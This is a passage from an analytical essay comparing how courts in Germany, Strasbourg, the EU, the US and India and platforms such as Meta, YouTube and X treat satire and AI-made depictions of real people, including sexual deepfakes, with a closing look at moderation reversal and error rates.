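The allowed lines are rude, but each relates to something Erdoğan had done or was responsible for. The appeal court upheld the result in Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht Hamburg's *Persönlichkeitsrechtsverletzung* (2018). It said that free speech carries less weight the further a remark moves from the conduct it criticises towards merely disparaging the person.

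Erdoğan doubted that the line about rubber masks had anything to do with the police. The appeal judges agreed there was some reason for doubt, since Böhmermann had promised a string of insults with no particular point. They allowed the line anyway because the average viewer would connect it with the police, whatever Böhmermann intended. The German test also involves an imagined audience, but the judges used it to decide what the satire criticised, not whether anyone would take it as fact.

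Böhmermann's running disclaimer didn't help him, because the appeal judges reasoned that a speaker can't cancel an insult by announcing that it is only an example, particularly while trying to get laughs. An American disclaimer works differently, because readers learn from it that the piece makes no factual claim. Nobody in the Hamburg case thought the poem made one, so a disclaimer had no misunderstanding to correct.

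The regional court assumed that the poem was art, while the appeal court thought the programme too flippant and carelessly made to qualify, but both courts banned the same lines. Public prosecutors had dropped a criminal investigation because they found no intent to insult, but the civil courts didn't require such intent. In 2019 the Federal Court of Justice refused a further appeal, according to W&V's *Böhmermanns "Schmähkritik" über Erdogan bleibt verboten*. Etteldorf (2022), in *Federal Constitutional Court refuses to examine partial prohibition of poem*, reports that the Constitutional Court declined to take up Böhmermann's complaint in January 2022, which left the partial ban in place.

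A moderation model that gives each post a single label can't reproduce this outcome. It must either remove the six lawful lines with the rest of the poem or leave the 18 unlawful ones up. The regional court chose the narrower ban, which would rarely be possible with a picture, because the poem and its purpose remained understandable without the barred lines.

### Three cases in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression (Article 10) and private life, including reputation (Article 8). The judges mostly examine whether the national courts weighed these rights properly, so a ruling against punishing a cartoonist does not mean that they approve of the cartoon.

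Their best-known case on sexual satire began with *Apocalypse*, a huge painting by Otto Mühl that a Viennese gallery exhibited in 1998. Mühl had stuck newspaper photographs of famous people's heads on painted naked bodies in sexual positions. The painting showed Walter Meischberger, a member of parliament for the far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ), ejaculating on Mother Teresa. A visitor later threw red paint over that part of the picture. Meischberger sued and lost at first, but an appeal court banned the gallery from exhibiting the painting.

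In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by four votes to three that the ban violated Article 10. The majority called the painting a caricature with satirical elements because the bodies were unrealistic and black bars covered the eyes. They read the scene as a comment on Meischberger's public role, possibly a counter-attack on a party that had harshly criticised Mühl. A close-up of one politician would be a harder case, because the majority also relied on some facts that are unlikely to recur: the painting showed 33 other people, most of them better known than Meischberger, red paint had already covered his body, and the ban had no limit in time or place.

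The dissenting judges gave different reasons. Judge Loucaides found no satire in the painting. He thought an image was satirical only if the observer could detect a meaningful criticism in it, and he saw just "a senseless, disgusting combination of lewd images". Judges Spielmann and Jebens accepted that the painting might convey a message through satire, but thought Meischberger's dignity should prevail anyway. They cited the Strauß ruling with approval. They also objected that Mühl had used a photograph of Meischberger without his consent, because in their view control over one's own image is part of private life.

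Loucaides and the majority disagreed about whether the painting was satire, even though all seven judges were experienced and had the same painting and facts before them. Spielmann and Jebens show that agreement on that question would not have decided the case.

Their footnotes mention another German decision about Strauß, from 1984. A street-theatre procession had put him on the same float as prominent Nazis, and the Constitutional Court held that artistic freedom protected it unless there was evidence of a very serious violation of his rights. Being grouped with Nazis is arguably worse for a politician than being drawn as a pig. The difference between the rulings makes more sense if German law gives sexual humiliation a special status, as the Hamburg judgments also suggest.

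In *Sousa Goucha v. Portugal* (2016), the complaint to the European Court of Human Rights came from the target of the joke. Manuel Luís Goucha, a well-known television presenter, had spoken publicly about being gay. In 2009 a late-night comedy quiz asked who Portugal's best female presenter was and gave his name as the right answer. The Portuguese courts refused to act against the programme, partly because they thought a reasonable person would not take such a joke as defamation in that setting.

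The Strasbourg Court found no violation. Goucha had also complained of discrimination, and according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Court called the relevant passages "debatable" and said they "could have been avoided", but saw no discriminatory intent. *Sousa Goucha v Portugal* (2016), a commentary on the judgment, objects that the Court deferred to the national judges instead of giving its own reasons why this joke was acceptable and others might not be. This makes it hard to extract a rule from the judgment, which establishes that Portugal was allowed to tolerate the joke but leaves open whether it could have punished it.

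The third case involved a woman who was the mayor's deputy in a Portuguese town. A political opponent, Patrício Monteiro Telo de Abreu, posted three cartoons by another artist on his blog. They showed the mayor as a donkey and his deputy as a half-naked sow. The Portuguese courts convicted him of aggravated defamation and fined him. The European Court of Human Rights' *Patrício Monteiro Telo de Abreu v. Portugal* (2022) describes the cartoons as targeting the local council as a whole.

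In *Affaire Patrício Monteiro Telo de Abreu c. Portugal* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 10. According to the headnote to the French-language judgment, the national judges had taken the cartoons out of context and paid too little attention to the political debate and the blogger's intent. The Court considered the cartoons to be within the exaggeration and provocation typical of satire. Balzaretti's *Political Satire and Sexist Stereotypes* (2022) critically examines how the judgment treats the sexist stereotypes in the cartoons. Such stereotypes matter for D as well. A cartoonist who draws a male mayor as a donkey is calling him stupid, but a female deputy's stockings and bare breasts have nothing to do with her work. The Hamburg judges would probably have asked what the cartoonist was criticising with the nudity.

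The satirist's side won all three cases. Given the votes and reasons, a later case could still end differently, especially if the picture singles out one person, uses a realistic image or has no visible connection to public life.

### Parody under EU copyright law

The EU's Court of Justice, a separate court in Luxembourg, considered parody in a copyright case, *Deckmyn* (2014). A far-right Flemish politician had handed out calendars based on the cover of a well-known comic book. The original cover showed a character throwing coins to people. The calendar showed the mayor of Ghent throwing them to people in veils and people of colour.

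The Court, whose definition of parody is quoted in the first section, also held that a parody need not be about the original work. The calendar could therefore count as a parody even though it attacked the mayor rather than the comic. Under *Campbell*, American law gives a weaker defence to a work that borrows from one source to mock something else.

In *Deckmyn*, the national judge still had to fairly balance the copyright holders' interests against free expression. If the calendar conveyed a racist message, the copyright holders had a legitimate interest in keeping their comic from being associated with it. So even the European definition of parody, which doesn't mention cruelty or dignity, doesn't decide the outcome by itself. The interest at stake belonged to the copyright holders, and the mayor's feelings about the picture were a matter for other laws.

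In the 2026 *Pelham* ruling, over a two-second sample from a Kraftwerk track, the Court held that a pastiche must be in a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue with the work it borrows from. It need not be humorous. A face-swapped film scene might qualify if viewers can recognise how it responds to the film. Its maker would then be protected against a copyright claim by the film studio, but not against a claim by the politician whose face was used.

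### Delhi: caricature and the right to one's own persona

Indian celebrities increasingly sue over "personality rights", a claim to control the use of one's name, face and voice. The Delhi High Court has granted interim protection to film stars, a cricketer and a deputy chief minister, among others. Plaintiffs often sue unidentified people and ask for online platforms to take material down.

In August 2026 Justice Anup Jairam Bhambhani was more cautious in a suit by Alakh Pandey, founder of the education company PhysicsWallah. He wanted to ensure that personality rights don't "extinguish an entire genre of expression including caricature, lampooning or parody" (Srivastava, *Personality rights cannot be used to stifle freedom of expression, satire*). He thought Pandey's claim might be too broad, so he ordered the removal of only three kinds of material: sexually vulgar content, content that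 makes money from Pandey's persona without a licence, and impersonation (Business Standard, *Personality rights shouldn't be used to curb parody, caricature*, 2026).

The interim order poses two difficulties for satirists. The judge's warning covered parody that "may not amount to commercial exploitation", but many satirists are paid, and a video with advertising in some sense makes money from the politician's face. Srivastava also describes part of the material the order restrains as "derogatory", a word that covers most caricature. In October Gautam Bhatia, a lawyer the court had appointed as an independent adviser, urged the court to go further. Thapliyal (2026), in *Broad 'Personality Rights' Claims Risk Free Speech*, reports Bhatia's argument that satire, memes and fan works deserve protection from personality rights claims.

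### What "evidently" satirical changes in the AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required anyone who uses an AI system to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. It doesn't ban any depiction. If the deepfake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous" work, the duty is limited to disclosing it in an appropriate way that doesn't spoil the work. For example, a comedy programme could put the notice in its opening titles instead of showing it during the joke.

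So satire still needs a label, but the label can be less intrusive only if the satire is evident, and the maker's good intentions are not enough to meet that condition.

This produces an odd result for deadpan humour. If the minister in B announces a tax on the moon, the clip is evidently satirical and can carry a discreet notice, even though viewers hardly need it. If he calmly confuses two countries, the satire may not be evident, so the clip needs the full, prominent label. *The Onion* would say that this label ruins the jokes that depend on fooling people for a moment. The EU would presumably answer that these jokes also mislead people for longer, which is a strong answer in the case of short videos.

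Whoever publishes the deepfake, called the "deployer" in the Act, is the first to decide whether the satire is evident. National authorities and courts can later disagree, and a company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a breach. The Act doesn't count people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, so a television station that makes B has a duty to label it under this article, but someone who makes it for fun doesn't. A platform that merely hosts the clip isn't its deployer either, so its moderation model has to apply a different test from the one in Article 50(4).

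A label doesn't make a deepfake lawful. German law was strict about realistic alterations long before the Act. In 2005 the Constitutional Court considered a satirical photomontage that slightly stretched the face of Ron Sommer, a former head of Deutsche Telekom. The judges reasoned that people expect a photograph to show what someone really looks like, so an alteration they can't detect is a false statement about the person, even in an obvious joke. B and C raise the same problem on a much larger scale.

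### Consent to sexual images

Under a dignity test, a judge decides whether a depiction is humiliating enough to be unlawful. A consent rule gives the person depicted much more control. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images, including AI-made ones, without the subject's consent.

The Act calls AI-made intimate depictions "digital forgeries". It defines a digital forgery as an intimate depiction of an identifiable person, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person viewing it as a whole would find indistinguishable from an authentic one. Defamation law has a similar reasonable-reader test, but the Act's test concerns how real the picture looks. The Act doesn't say whether a caption such as "parody" makes a realistic picture distinguishable from an authentic one.

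For pictures of adults, a prosecutor also has to prove that

- the subject did not consent to publication,
- the subject had not voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting,
- what it shows is not a matter of public concern, and
- the publisher meant to cause harm, or did cause it.

Political satire would have to rely on the condition about public concern, a term the Act does not define. In a realistic version of D, the politician's defence of an unpopular law is clearly a matter of public concern, but the condition refers to what is depicted, which is a sexual act that never took place. A protester could argue that the picture as a whole is about the law, but a prosecutor could answer that anyone can link a pornographic picture to a law by adding a caption.

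The Act's takedown rules are broader because they do not repeat the condition about public concern. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, which must identify the image and state a good-faith belief that it is non-consensual. A platform could therefore have to remove an image that its maker could lawfully publish, and the 48-hour deadline gives it a strong incentive not to examine whether the image is satire. Meta's Oversight Board has also ruled on sexualised images of public figures.

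### Minnesota's law on nudification tools

A Minnesota law prohibits companies from letting users "nudify" images of identifiable people, which means making a clothed person in a photograph appear undressed. The legislature had heard how people used nudification software to abuse others, mostly women. The governor signed the law in May 2026, and it was due to take effect on 1 August. In late July xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop it. People had used xAI's model Grok to nudify images of others, including children.

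xAI argued that the law violates the First Amendment because it has no consent requirement and no exemption for art, politics, medicine or science. It would therefore cover shirtless men, pictures that users make of themselves, political parody and images that nobody ever shares. The company contrasted this with *State v. Casillas* (2020), in which the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a law against sharing private sexual images because the legislature had limited it carefully. That law required intent and a lack of consent, and it exempted protected speech such as journalism.

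Federal judge Donovan Frank denied xAI a temporary order and then, by early September, a preliminary injunction. His main reason was that xAI had waited almost three months to sue. He did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Mike Masnick, writing for Techdirt, considers such a delay normal for a challenge to a new law and expects a higher court to strike the law down eventually. He accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping people from nudifying others without consent, but worries that xAI will win because the law is badly drafted and that many people will mistake the win for approval of nudifying tools.

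The Minnesota law applies when an image is generated, before there is a publication to assess. A company that wants to be sure it complies will refuse all such requests, including one for a bare-chested president on a horse.

### Should nude political satire be exempt?

Satirists have often mocked the powerful by depicting them naked, an obvious way to show vanity, as in "The Emperor's New Clothes." A law that covers every nude image of a politician would remove some serious political criticism along with the abuse, and politicians could use it to suppress embarrassing pictures by calling them intimate. The majority in *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler* protected a far more explicit image than most protesters would make.

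The argument against an exemption starts from the experience of the person depicted. The joint dissent in that case quotes Eric Barendt, a free speech scholar, who argued in 2005 that a magazine that prints a computer-made nude of a celebrity should get no extra protection for having meant it as a joke. He would treat it as an assault on the woman's dignity. Such an image took some skill to make then. Now that anyone can produce one in seconds, an exemption for satire would also be easy to abuse, because a harasser would only have to add a slogan. The burden would fall mainly on women in politics, who might reasonably decide that public life isn't worth it.

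The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise sharing AI-made sexual images without consent if this is likely to cause serious harm. The requirement is without prejudice to freedom of expression and the arts, so courts must still decide when those freedoms protect sharing such an image.

An exemption that depends on the caption is the worst option, since anyone can add a caption. Requiring a connection between the nudity and the politician's conduct, as the Hamburg courts did for the poem, is better in principle. It would allow the emperor picture but not a pornographic scene with a slogan about taxes. But the seven judges in Strasbourg couldn't agree on whether Mühl's painting had any such connection. It is easier to judge how real a picture looks, and an exemption for plainly artificial images would protect drawings and crude collages but not convincing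 fakes. However, it would leave someone humiliated by an obvious cartoon with no remedy, which German judges found unacceptable in the Strauß ruling.

### How A to D fare under these tests

| | Dignity and image rights, mainly German | Consent and labelling rules | American defamation law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, politician as animal | Lawful, unless it is sexual or aims at religion or ethnicity | None apply | Protected |
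| B, realistic video of a minister | Risky if viewers can't see that it is fake | Professional makers must disclose the fake; how prominently depends on how evident the satire is | Uncertain, leaning towards protected |
| C, the same kind of video of a volunteer | Probably unlawful | The same disclosure duty as B | The volunteer has a real chance |
| D, sexualised protest image | Probably unlawful, even if plainly artificial | A crime in the US only if it looks real and meets the other conditions | Protected if plainly artificial |

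A is lawful almost everywhere, and the Portuguese caricatures of a donkey and a sow support that. The German exceptions depend on details that a model could easily miss. Comparing a politician to a pig is usually a routine insult, but the Hamburg judges gave it extra weight because Erdoğan is a Muslim.

American and German law differ less than one might expect on a clip that puts invented words in a minister's mouth. In the United States, a claim would depend on whether the clip damages the minister's reputation, while in Germany the invented words can violate the minister's rights even if they aren't shameful. An obvious joke is safe in both countries.

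The volunteer in C gains the most. An American court might reject her defamation claim if the clip merely made her look silly. A German court could rule for her because the video shows her saying something she never said and there is no public controversy for it to comment on. To stop further publication there, she doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. The AI Act may not require a label on the video, though, because someone who mocks a charity volunteer is probably an amateur.

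The laws differ mainly on D. If the image is plainly artificial, American defamation law protects it because nobody would believe it, and the Take It Down Act's criminal rule does not cover it for much the same reason. German judges would start from the sexual content and look for a connection to what the politician had done, which the caption alone would probably not establish. The Delhi order would cover the image as sexually vulgar. The outcome in Strasbourg is hard to predict because the image shows only one politician, without the many other figures that helped Mühl's gallery win by a single vote.

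## How platforms rule on satire and how often they are reversed

Most mocking posts never reach a court. The company that hosts them decides whether they stay up, using its own rules, which can be stricter or looser than the law. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has the best public record of such decisions because an outside panel, the Oversight Board, reviews some of them and publishes its reasons. Meta funds the Board and must follow its rulings on individual posts. It must also respond to the Board's policy recommendations but can reject them.

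### Meta's rules

*Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025) says Meta may allow satire that would otherwise break its rules. Meta's published standards allow this only if the post includes the offending content to mock or criticise it, or to mock whoever it is attributed to. For example, a racist line in a cartoon politician's speech bubble can stay if the cartoon is attacking the politician's racism.

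Facebook's satire exception is what remains of a broader exception for humour, which the company dropped around the time of a civil rights audit in July 2020. Facebook said it couldn't define what people find funny in a way that worked at its scale, according to the Oversight Board's *“Two buttons” meme* decision of 2021. The satire exception defined satire as irony, exaggeration, mockery or absurdity used "with the intent to expose or critique people, behaviors, or opinions". Reviewers therefore have to judge intent, often from little more than the post itself.

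The satire exception matters only when a post would otherwise break a rule. Three rules cover most mocking pictures of real people. The table lists them as Meta explained them in 2026, mainly in the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*.

| Rule | What it forbids | Does it protect public figures? | Does the person depicted have to report the post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings" | Putting a real person's head or face on a body that is nude, nearly nude, having sex or in a sexually suggestive pose | Yes | No |
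| "Unwanted manipulated imagery" | Digitally changing how someone looks | No, if they are adults | Yes |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | Private, non-commercial sexual or nearly nude images, including AI-made ones, with some sign that the person did not agree | Yes | No, if there is another sign, such as a vengeful caption or a media report |

Meta removes misinformation only if it is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. A fake video of a politician usually stays up under this rule, and Meta then decides whether to label it. Meta has an ordinary "AI Info" label and a more prominent "High Risk" one, which it reserves for media with a "particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public" about something important. It also requires users to disclose when they have digitally created or altered photorealistic video or realistic audio,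 and it may penalise those who don't.

### Likeness complaints on YouTube and X

When YouTube reviews a privacy complaint about a synthetic video, parody counts in the uploader's favour but doesn't guarantee that the video stays up. Since June 2024, people have been able to use this process to ask for the removal of synthetic videos that imitate their face or voice. YouTube considers whether the video looks realistic, whether the uploader disclosed that it is synthetic, whether viewers can identify the person, and whether it is parody, satire or otherwise of public interest. If the person is well known, it also considers whether the video shows them doing something such as committing a crime or endorsing a candidate.

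X relies more on account labels. Since April 2025, parody accounts have had to put a word such as "parody" or "fake" at the start of their name and use a different profile picture from the person they imitate. X's rule on misleading media also allows satire that doesn't seriously confuse people about whether the media is authentic. An account label, like the word "PARODY" in Kohls's title, is lost when someone reposts the clip without it.

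The differences matter most to private people. The volunteer in C could complain to YouTube about a video that shows her saying something she never said. Meta's rule on manipulated imagery would not help her, because Meta applies it only to changes in how a person looks, not to what the person seems to say or do.

### A meme that two moderators removed for different reasons

On 24 December 2020, a Facebook user in the United States posted a version of a well-known cartoon in which a sweating man can't decide which of two red buttons to press. The user replaced the man's face with a Turkish flag. The buttons read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it".

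Two moderators reviewed the meme shortly after each other. One thought it was hate speech, and the other thought it broke a separate rule against mocking victims. Facebook removed it under the rule about victims and told the user so. When the user appealed, Facebook decided that the hate speech rule applied instead, but kept the meme down and didn't tell the user that the reason had changed. It later told the Board that the rule about victims had never applied, because the meme did not depict or name a real victim.

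Facebook argued that the sweating character could be condemning the two statements or embracing them. Most of the Board disagreed, because the format is used to expose contradictions and they read this example as an attack on the Turkish government for denying the genocide while also justifying it. They pointed to the flag, Turkey's official position and the "thinking face" emoji above the meme, which people often use sarcastically. They restored the meme under an exception for sharing hateful statements to condemn them, and thought the satire exception could apply too.

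The minority also wanted to protect satire, but they weren't convinced that this was satire, because the user might have agreed with both statements. They thought satire could be ambiguous as long as its target was clear, and that a user whose satire isn't obvious should state the intent. The majority replied that satire loses its effect if people have to announce it, much as *The Onion* later argued in its brief.

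The majority had the better argument, because someone who believed both statements would have little reason to present them as a painful choice. But this reading depends on knowing the meme, and a moderator who has never seen it sees only a flag, a cartoon and two hateful sentences. The Board recommended giving moderators more time and letting them consult local teams who know the background.

The case also shows a risk of using moderation records as reference labels. Both moderators would have removed the meme, so a record of only the action taken would show them in full agreement. But they disagreed about the reason, and the Board thought both were wrong.

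### Which pictures count as sexual

In August 2024 a Facebook user posted an altered version of the poster for the comedy film *Dumb and Dumber*, with the faces of Kamala Harris and her running mate Tim Walz in place of the actors'. As in the original, the two figures pinch each other's nipples through their clothes. The caption was a shrug and two middle fingers. Meta removed the picture as "derogatory sexualized photoshop".

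When the Oversight Board asked about the post, Meta restored it and explained that pinching a nipple through clothing doesn't count as sexual activity under its rules. Meta's explanation was unrelated to satire, but the Board called the picture "nothing more than a commonplace satirical image of prominent politicians". It warned that removing such posts during an election makes it harder to criticise candidates. Meta had previously reported adopting proper procedures for assessing satire, as the Board recommended after the two-buttons case, but the Board noted that Meta had published nothing to demonstrate this.

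The Board has been much stricter about nudity. Earlier in 2024 it considered explicit AI images that put the faces of two female public figures, one from India and one from the United States, on naked bodies. It held that both images broke the same rule, though Meta had handled them differently. According to the Oversight Board's *New Decision Addresses Meta’s Rules on Non-Consensual Deepfake Intimate Images*, an appeal over the Indian woman's image closed automatically, and Meta removed the image only after the Board took the case. Software had removed the American woman's image because it was already in a bank of known violations.

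In June 2026 the Board extended its approach to a case involving a private woman. An eight-second Instagram video showed her adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. A friend reported it as an AI fake made without her consent. Meta restricted the video to adults but left it up, reasoning that without a report from the woman herself, it had no sign that she was a real person. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video. It considers AI-made sexual impersonation non-consensual by default and wants Meta to treat it as a sign that the person did not consent.

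The Board has also repeatedly asked Meta to replace the word "derogatory" in the rule on sexualised photoshop with "non-consensual". Reviewers would then no longer have to decide whether a naked picture insults or flatters its subject. But almost no satire has its target's consent, so decisions would depend heavily on what counts as "sexualized". That would still be the question for the *Dumb and Dumber* picture, which Harris and Walz hadn't agreed to.

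### When Meta thinks the poster was joking

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted an apparently AI-generated video of a Labour councillor in Scotland. In it she says that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women", because white people do that too. The video looked realistic, though the sound didn't quite match her face. The same album contained a photograph of her and other named women at a protest against the far right. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) adds that the caption accused her of tax evasion without evidence. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician*, she and other counter-protesters had already reported threats and AI-made defamation.

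The councillor and another person reported the video. No human at Meta reviewed it, even after both appealed. After the Board took up the case, Meta's experts found no violation. They thought the rule on manipulated imagery didn't protect her because she was a public figure, and that the sentence was about some refugees rather than refugees in general. They also decided against a label, partly because the video "seems intended for comedic effect" and so was unlikely to seriously deceive the public.

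The Board ordered Meta to remove the video in September 2026, but its members disagreed about almost everything else. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) sets out their positions:

| Question | Majority | Minority views |
|---|---|---|
| Is it hate speech? | Yes, because it accuses refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes | No, because it is political speech aimed at the councillor's supposed views |
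| If it were not hate speech, what should Meta do about the deception? | Leave it up with a "High Risk" label | Use only the milder "AI Info" label; or remove it, because the harm is serious and Meta rarely applies labels in practice |

The Board also found that the bullying rules didn't require removal, because the councillor holds public office. The post was therefore removed for what it said about refugees, and faking the councillor's voice would not have been enough to justify removal. If a dataset recorded only "removed", the case would look like a ruling in the councillor's favour.

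The video's comic intent did not protect it. Like the two-buttons meme, it attributes a hateful idea to someone else to attack them. But the meme's maker rejected the statements about Armenians on the buttons, whereas the fake councillor's line only works as an attack if viewers accept that refugees are rapists and are angry with her for tolerating it. The satire exception protects people who mock a hateful claim, and it should not cover someone who relies on the claim to mock a third person. A model would need to work out which of these a post is doing, and it can't do that from the words alone.

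Meta also cited comic effect when it decided not to label a video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar, and it argued that the April 2026 election was still a long way off. A political Facebook page posted the eight-second clip in November 2025, when Magyar led the opposition. It shows him in an exaggerated rage about automated campaign calls. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026), the clip drew over 100,000 views, and 209 users reported it. Meta sent one of those reports for review, and an automated decision left the clip up.

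The clip received more than 3,000 reactions, and over 1,400 of them were laughing faces. These give Meta only weak support, because people also laugh at real politicians who lose their temper, so a laughing face doesn't show that the viewer spotted the fake. The 209 reports are also weak evidence that viewers were deceived, because users reported the clip for fraud, hateful conduct or unspecified violations, and some of them may just have supported Magyar. The Board might have clarified how much comic intent should count, but the poster deleted the clip, and the Board closed the case undecided in May 2026, after Magyar had become prime minister.

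The European Fact-Checking Standards Network, an association of fact-checkers, argued in a comment to the Board that comic intent shouldn't exempt a video from labelling if viewers could reasonably take it as a real event (EFCSN, 2026). It said that making fun of politicians is an effective way to campaign and that people scrolling on their phones give each clip little attention. The network also thought the clip referred to a leak of personal data on 200,000 activists and supporters from the app of Magyar's party, rather than to campaign calls in general. It identified the poster as an influencer associated with a network that supports Fidesz, the rival party.

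Labels can spoil some deadpan jokes that depend on a moment of belief, so the fact-checkers are too confident when they claim that labelling satire "doesn't defuse the joke". Their case is stronger for clips like this one, where the joke is the politician's exaggerated behaviour and still works with a small label. They also concede that, as far as they know, no technology reliably detects and labels AI-generated content, so Meta would still miss many clips if it adopted their standard.

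The Oversight Board agreed with Meta that a manipulated protest video could stay up, but thought Meta should have given it a "High Risk" label. The Board also overturned Meta's decision not to put that label on an AI video about the Israel-Iran conflict, and in that case it called for a separate set of rules on AI-generated content (Oversight Board, 2026).

### Mockery that never states the insult

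The other case the Board decided on the same day in September 2026 is the closest real counterpart to C. A young Muslim woman had given a news interview as a volunteer for a group that campaigns for better health education. Someone used the footage to make an AI video in which she announces her appointment to an official health role, then exercises and gives advice about healthy eating while eating junk food. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) reports that the post had over 5,000 views and drew comments ridiculing her weight and her hijab. *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the video was one of a series of fakes about her, some with tens of millions of views.

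A user reported the video and then appealed, and again no human reviewed it. Meta later defended leaving it up, saying it found no explicit "statements of inferiority about physical appearance", although it accepted that combining exercise with junk food could be an implicit comment on her looks. Meta also said its rule on manipulated imagery didn't apply, because she hadn't reported the post herself and the video changed her actions rather than her appearance.

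Meta's reading is a poor way to judge mockery, though it may be faithful to the rule's wording. A caricature almost never states its insult, and the commenters understood the point of this video even though the video didn't state it. If the rule requires a sentence saying that the woman is fat, people can mock her weight without breaking it by leaving that sentence out.

The Board overturned Meta's decision under the bullying and harassment policy, and Meta promised in *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) to comply within seven days. According to Kitson, the Board also recommended widening the manipulated-imagery rule to cover private people whom a deepfake shows saying or doing things they never did. In *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, Constantin (2026) quotes the Board as calling those rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate".

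The drawback of a wider rule is that any private person could complain about any fake clip of themselves, even a friendly one, and some people who are private by Meta's definition do things that deserve criticism. Requiring the person depicted to complain filters out clips that nobody minds, but the victim must still find and report the clip. For sexual images, the Board's answer is to let people choose trusted friends or relatives to report for them, which might also suit cases like this one.

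### How often reviewers overturn each other

In 2023 the Board issued more than 50 decisions and overturned Meta's original decision in about 90% of them. It chose those cases from roughly 400,000 appeals, and it looks for cases that affect many users or raise important questions. Some of its decisions, including the Harris and Walz ruling, are "summary decisions". The Board issues these short rulings only after Meta has admitted a mistake, so they always count as overturns.

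Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body in Dublin, settles disputes between users and platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. From its start in November 2024 to August 2025, it received nearly 10,000 disputes, of which about 3,300 fell within its remit. It decided over 1,500 and ruled against the platform in more than three-quarters of them. But many of those were default decisions, which users won because the platform never supplied the disputed post. A default decision does not show whether the post was satire or whether removing it was wrong.

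Meta's reports count posts restored after an appeal and posts restored without one. They sort these by rule, such as hateful conduct or bullying, and have no separate category for satire. In February 2024, Meta received more than 7.3 million appeals, and users could now add an explanation. By the Board's account, about eight in ten did so, and one in three of those chose "it was a joke". Harassers can also claim to have been joking, and the figure doesn't include how many of the people who chose that option got their posts back.

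*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of disagreement between moderators, examined five years of public logs from volunteer moderators in 24 Reddit communities, ending in November 2022. It counted a comment as disputed if at least two moderators took conflicting actions on it, such as one removing it and another approving it. Disputed cases accounted for 578,251 of the 4,272,178 actions, or 13.5%.

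The paper's abstract describes this as one in seven cases, but the percentage refers to actions, and each disputed case involves at least two. The 578,251 actions can therefore cover at most about 289,000 comments, under 8% of the 3.7 million in the logs. Most of the communities were political or controversial, and all had chosen to publish their logs, so the rate on the rest of Reddit could be quite different.

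Bots took part in 46% of the disputes. When a bot acted first, it removed the comment 95% of the time, compared with 31% when a human acted first. Alipour and colleagues call this overmoderation by bots. They also report that 87% of disputes began with a bot and ended with a human, which is hard to reconcile with bots appearing in fewer than half of them. It is therefore safer to conclude that bots mostly err towards removal and humans often undo it than to rely on the exact percentages. The Oversight Board (2024) has also found that Meta's automated systems misapply the rules because they handle context poorly.

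Moderators disagreed relatively often about trolling, where they have to guess what a user meant, as they do with satire. But the study has no category for satire, so it can't show how often they disagree about it.

The closest figure to a reversal rate for satire comes from a single cartoon, which was based on the crest of Colombia's national police and showed officers beating someone on the ground. Meta had mistakenly added it to a bank of forbidden images, so software removed every copy. In its 2022 decision, the Oversight Board reported that 215 people had appealed and 98% of them had won, yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board intervened. That rate measures one mistake that software repeated, however, and the cartoon mocked an institution rather than an identifiable person.

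None of the broader figures isolates satire, then, and the one that does can't be generalised.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, users appeal 2,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 800 posts. Critics can say that the platform reverses itself in 800 / 2,000 = 40% of appeals. The platform can reply that it reversed only 800 / 100,000 = 0.8% of its removals. Both figures are correct, but neither shows how many removals were wrong.

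Nobody appealed 98,000 of the removals, so we don't know how many of those were wrong. The users may have known that they had broken the rules, or they may have missed the notice, not cared enough about an old joke, or expected to lose. Even if every decision on appeal was right, the number of wrongful removals could be anywhere from 800 to 98,800.

The people who appeal are not a random sample either. A professional cartoonist has more reason to appeal a picture's removal than a teenager who reposted it, so appeals may contain more good satire than removals overall. The Board then chooses cases for their importance from the appeals that reach it, so a 90% overturn rate among those cases is compatible with a much lower error rate among ordinary posts.

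The second decision can also be wrong. Alipour and colleagues studied 11,587 pairs of conflicting actions by human moderators and found that the moderator who reversed a decision had, on average, 51 more days of experience than the one who made it. They interpret this as experts correcting their juniors. But 51 days is a small difference for people who may moderate for years, and senior moderators may get the last word because of their rank. In the two-buttons case, an appeal confirmed a removal that the Board later overturned, so the appeal would have counted as evidence that the moderators were right.

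Meta can also estimate its mistakes by checking a sample of its decisions. In January 2025 it said that one or two in every ten of its removals may have been mistakes. This is much higher than the 0.8% in the invented example, but the estimate covers every kind of post and does not include a separate figure for satire.

The invented platform could do the same for satire by taking a random sample of 1,000 removals that involved mockery of a real person and giving them to new reviewers who don't know the original decision. If the reviewers judge 120 of the removals to be wrong, the estimated error rate is 12%, give or take about two percentage points for chance. That estimate would still depend on those reviewers' standard, and a different panel might find 60 or 200 wrong removals.

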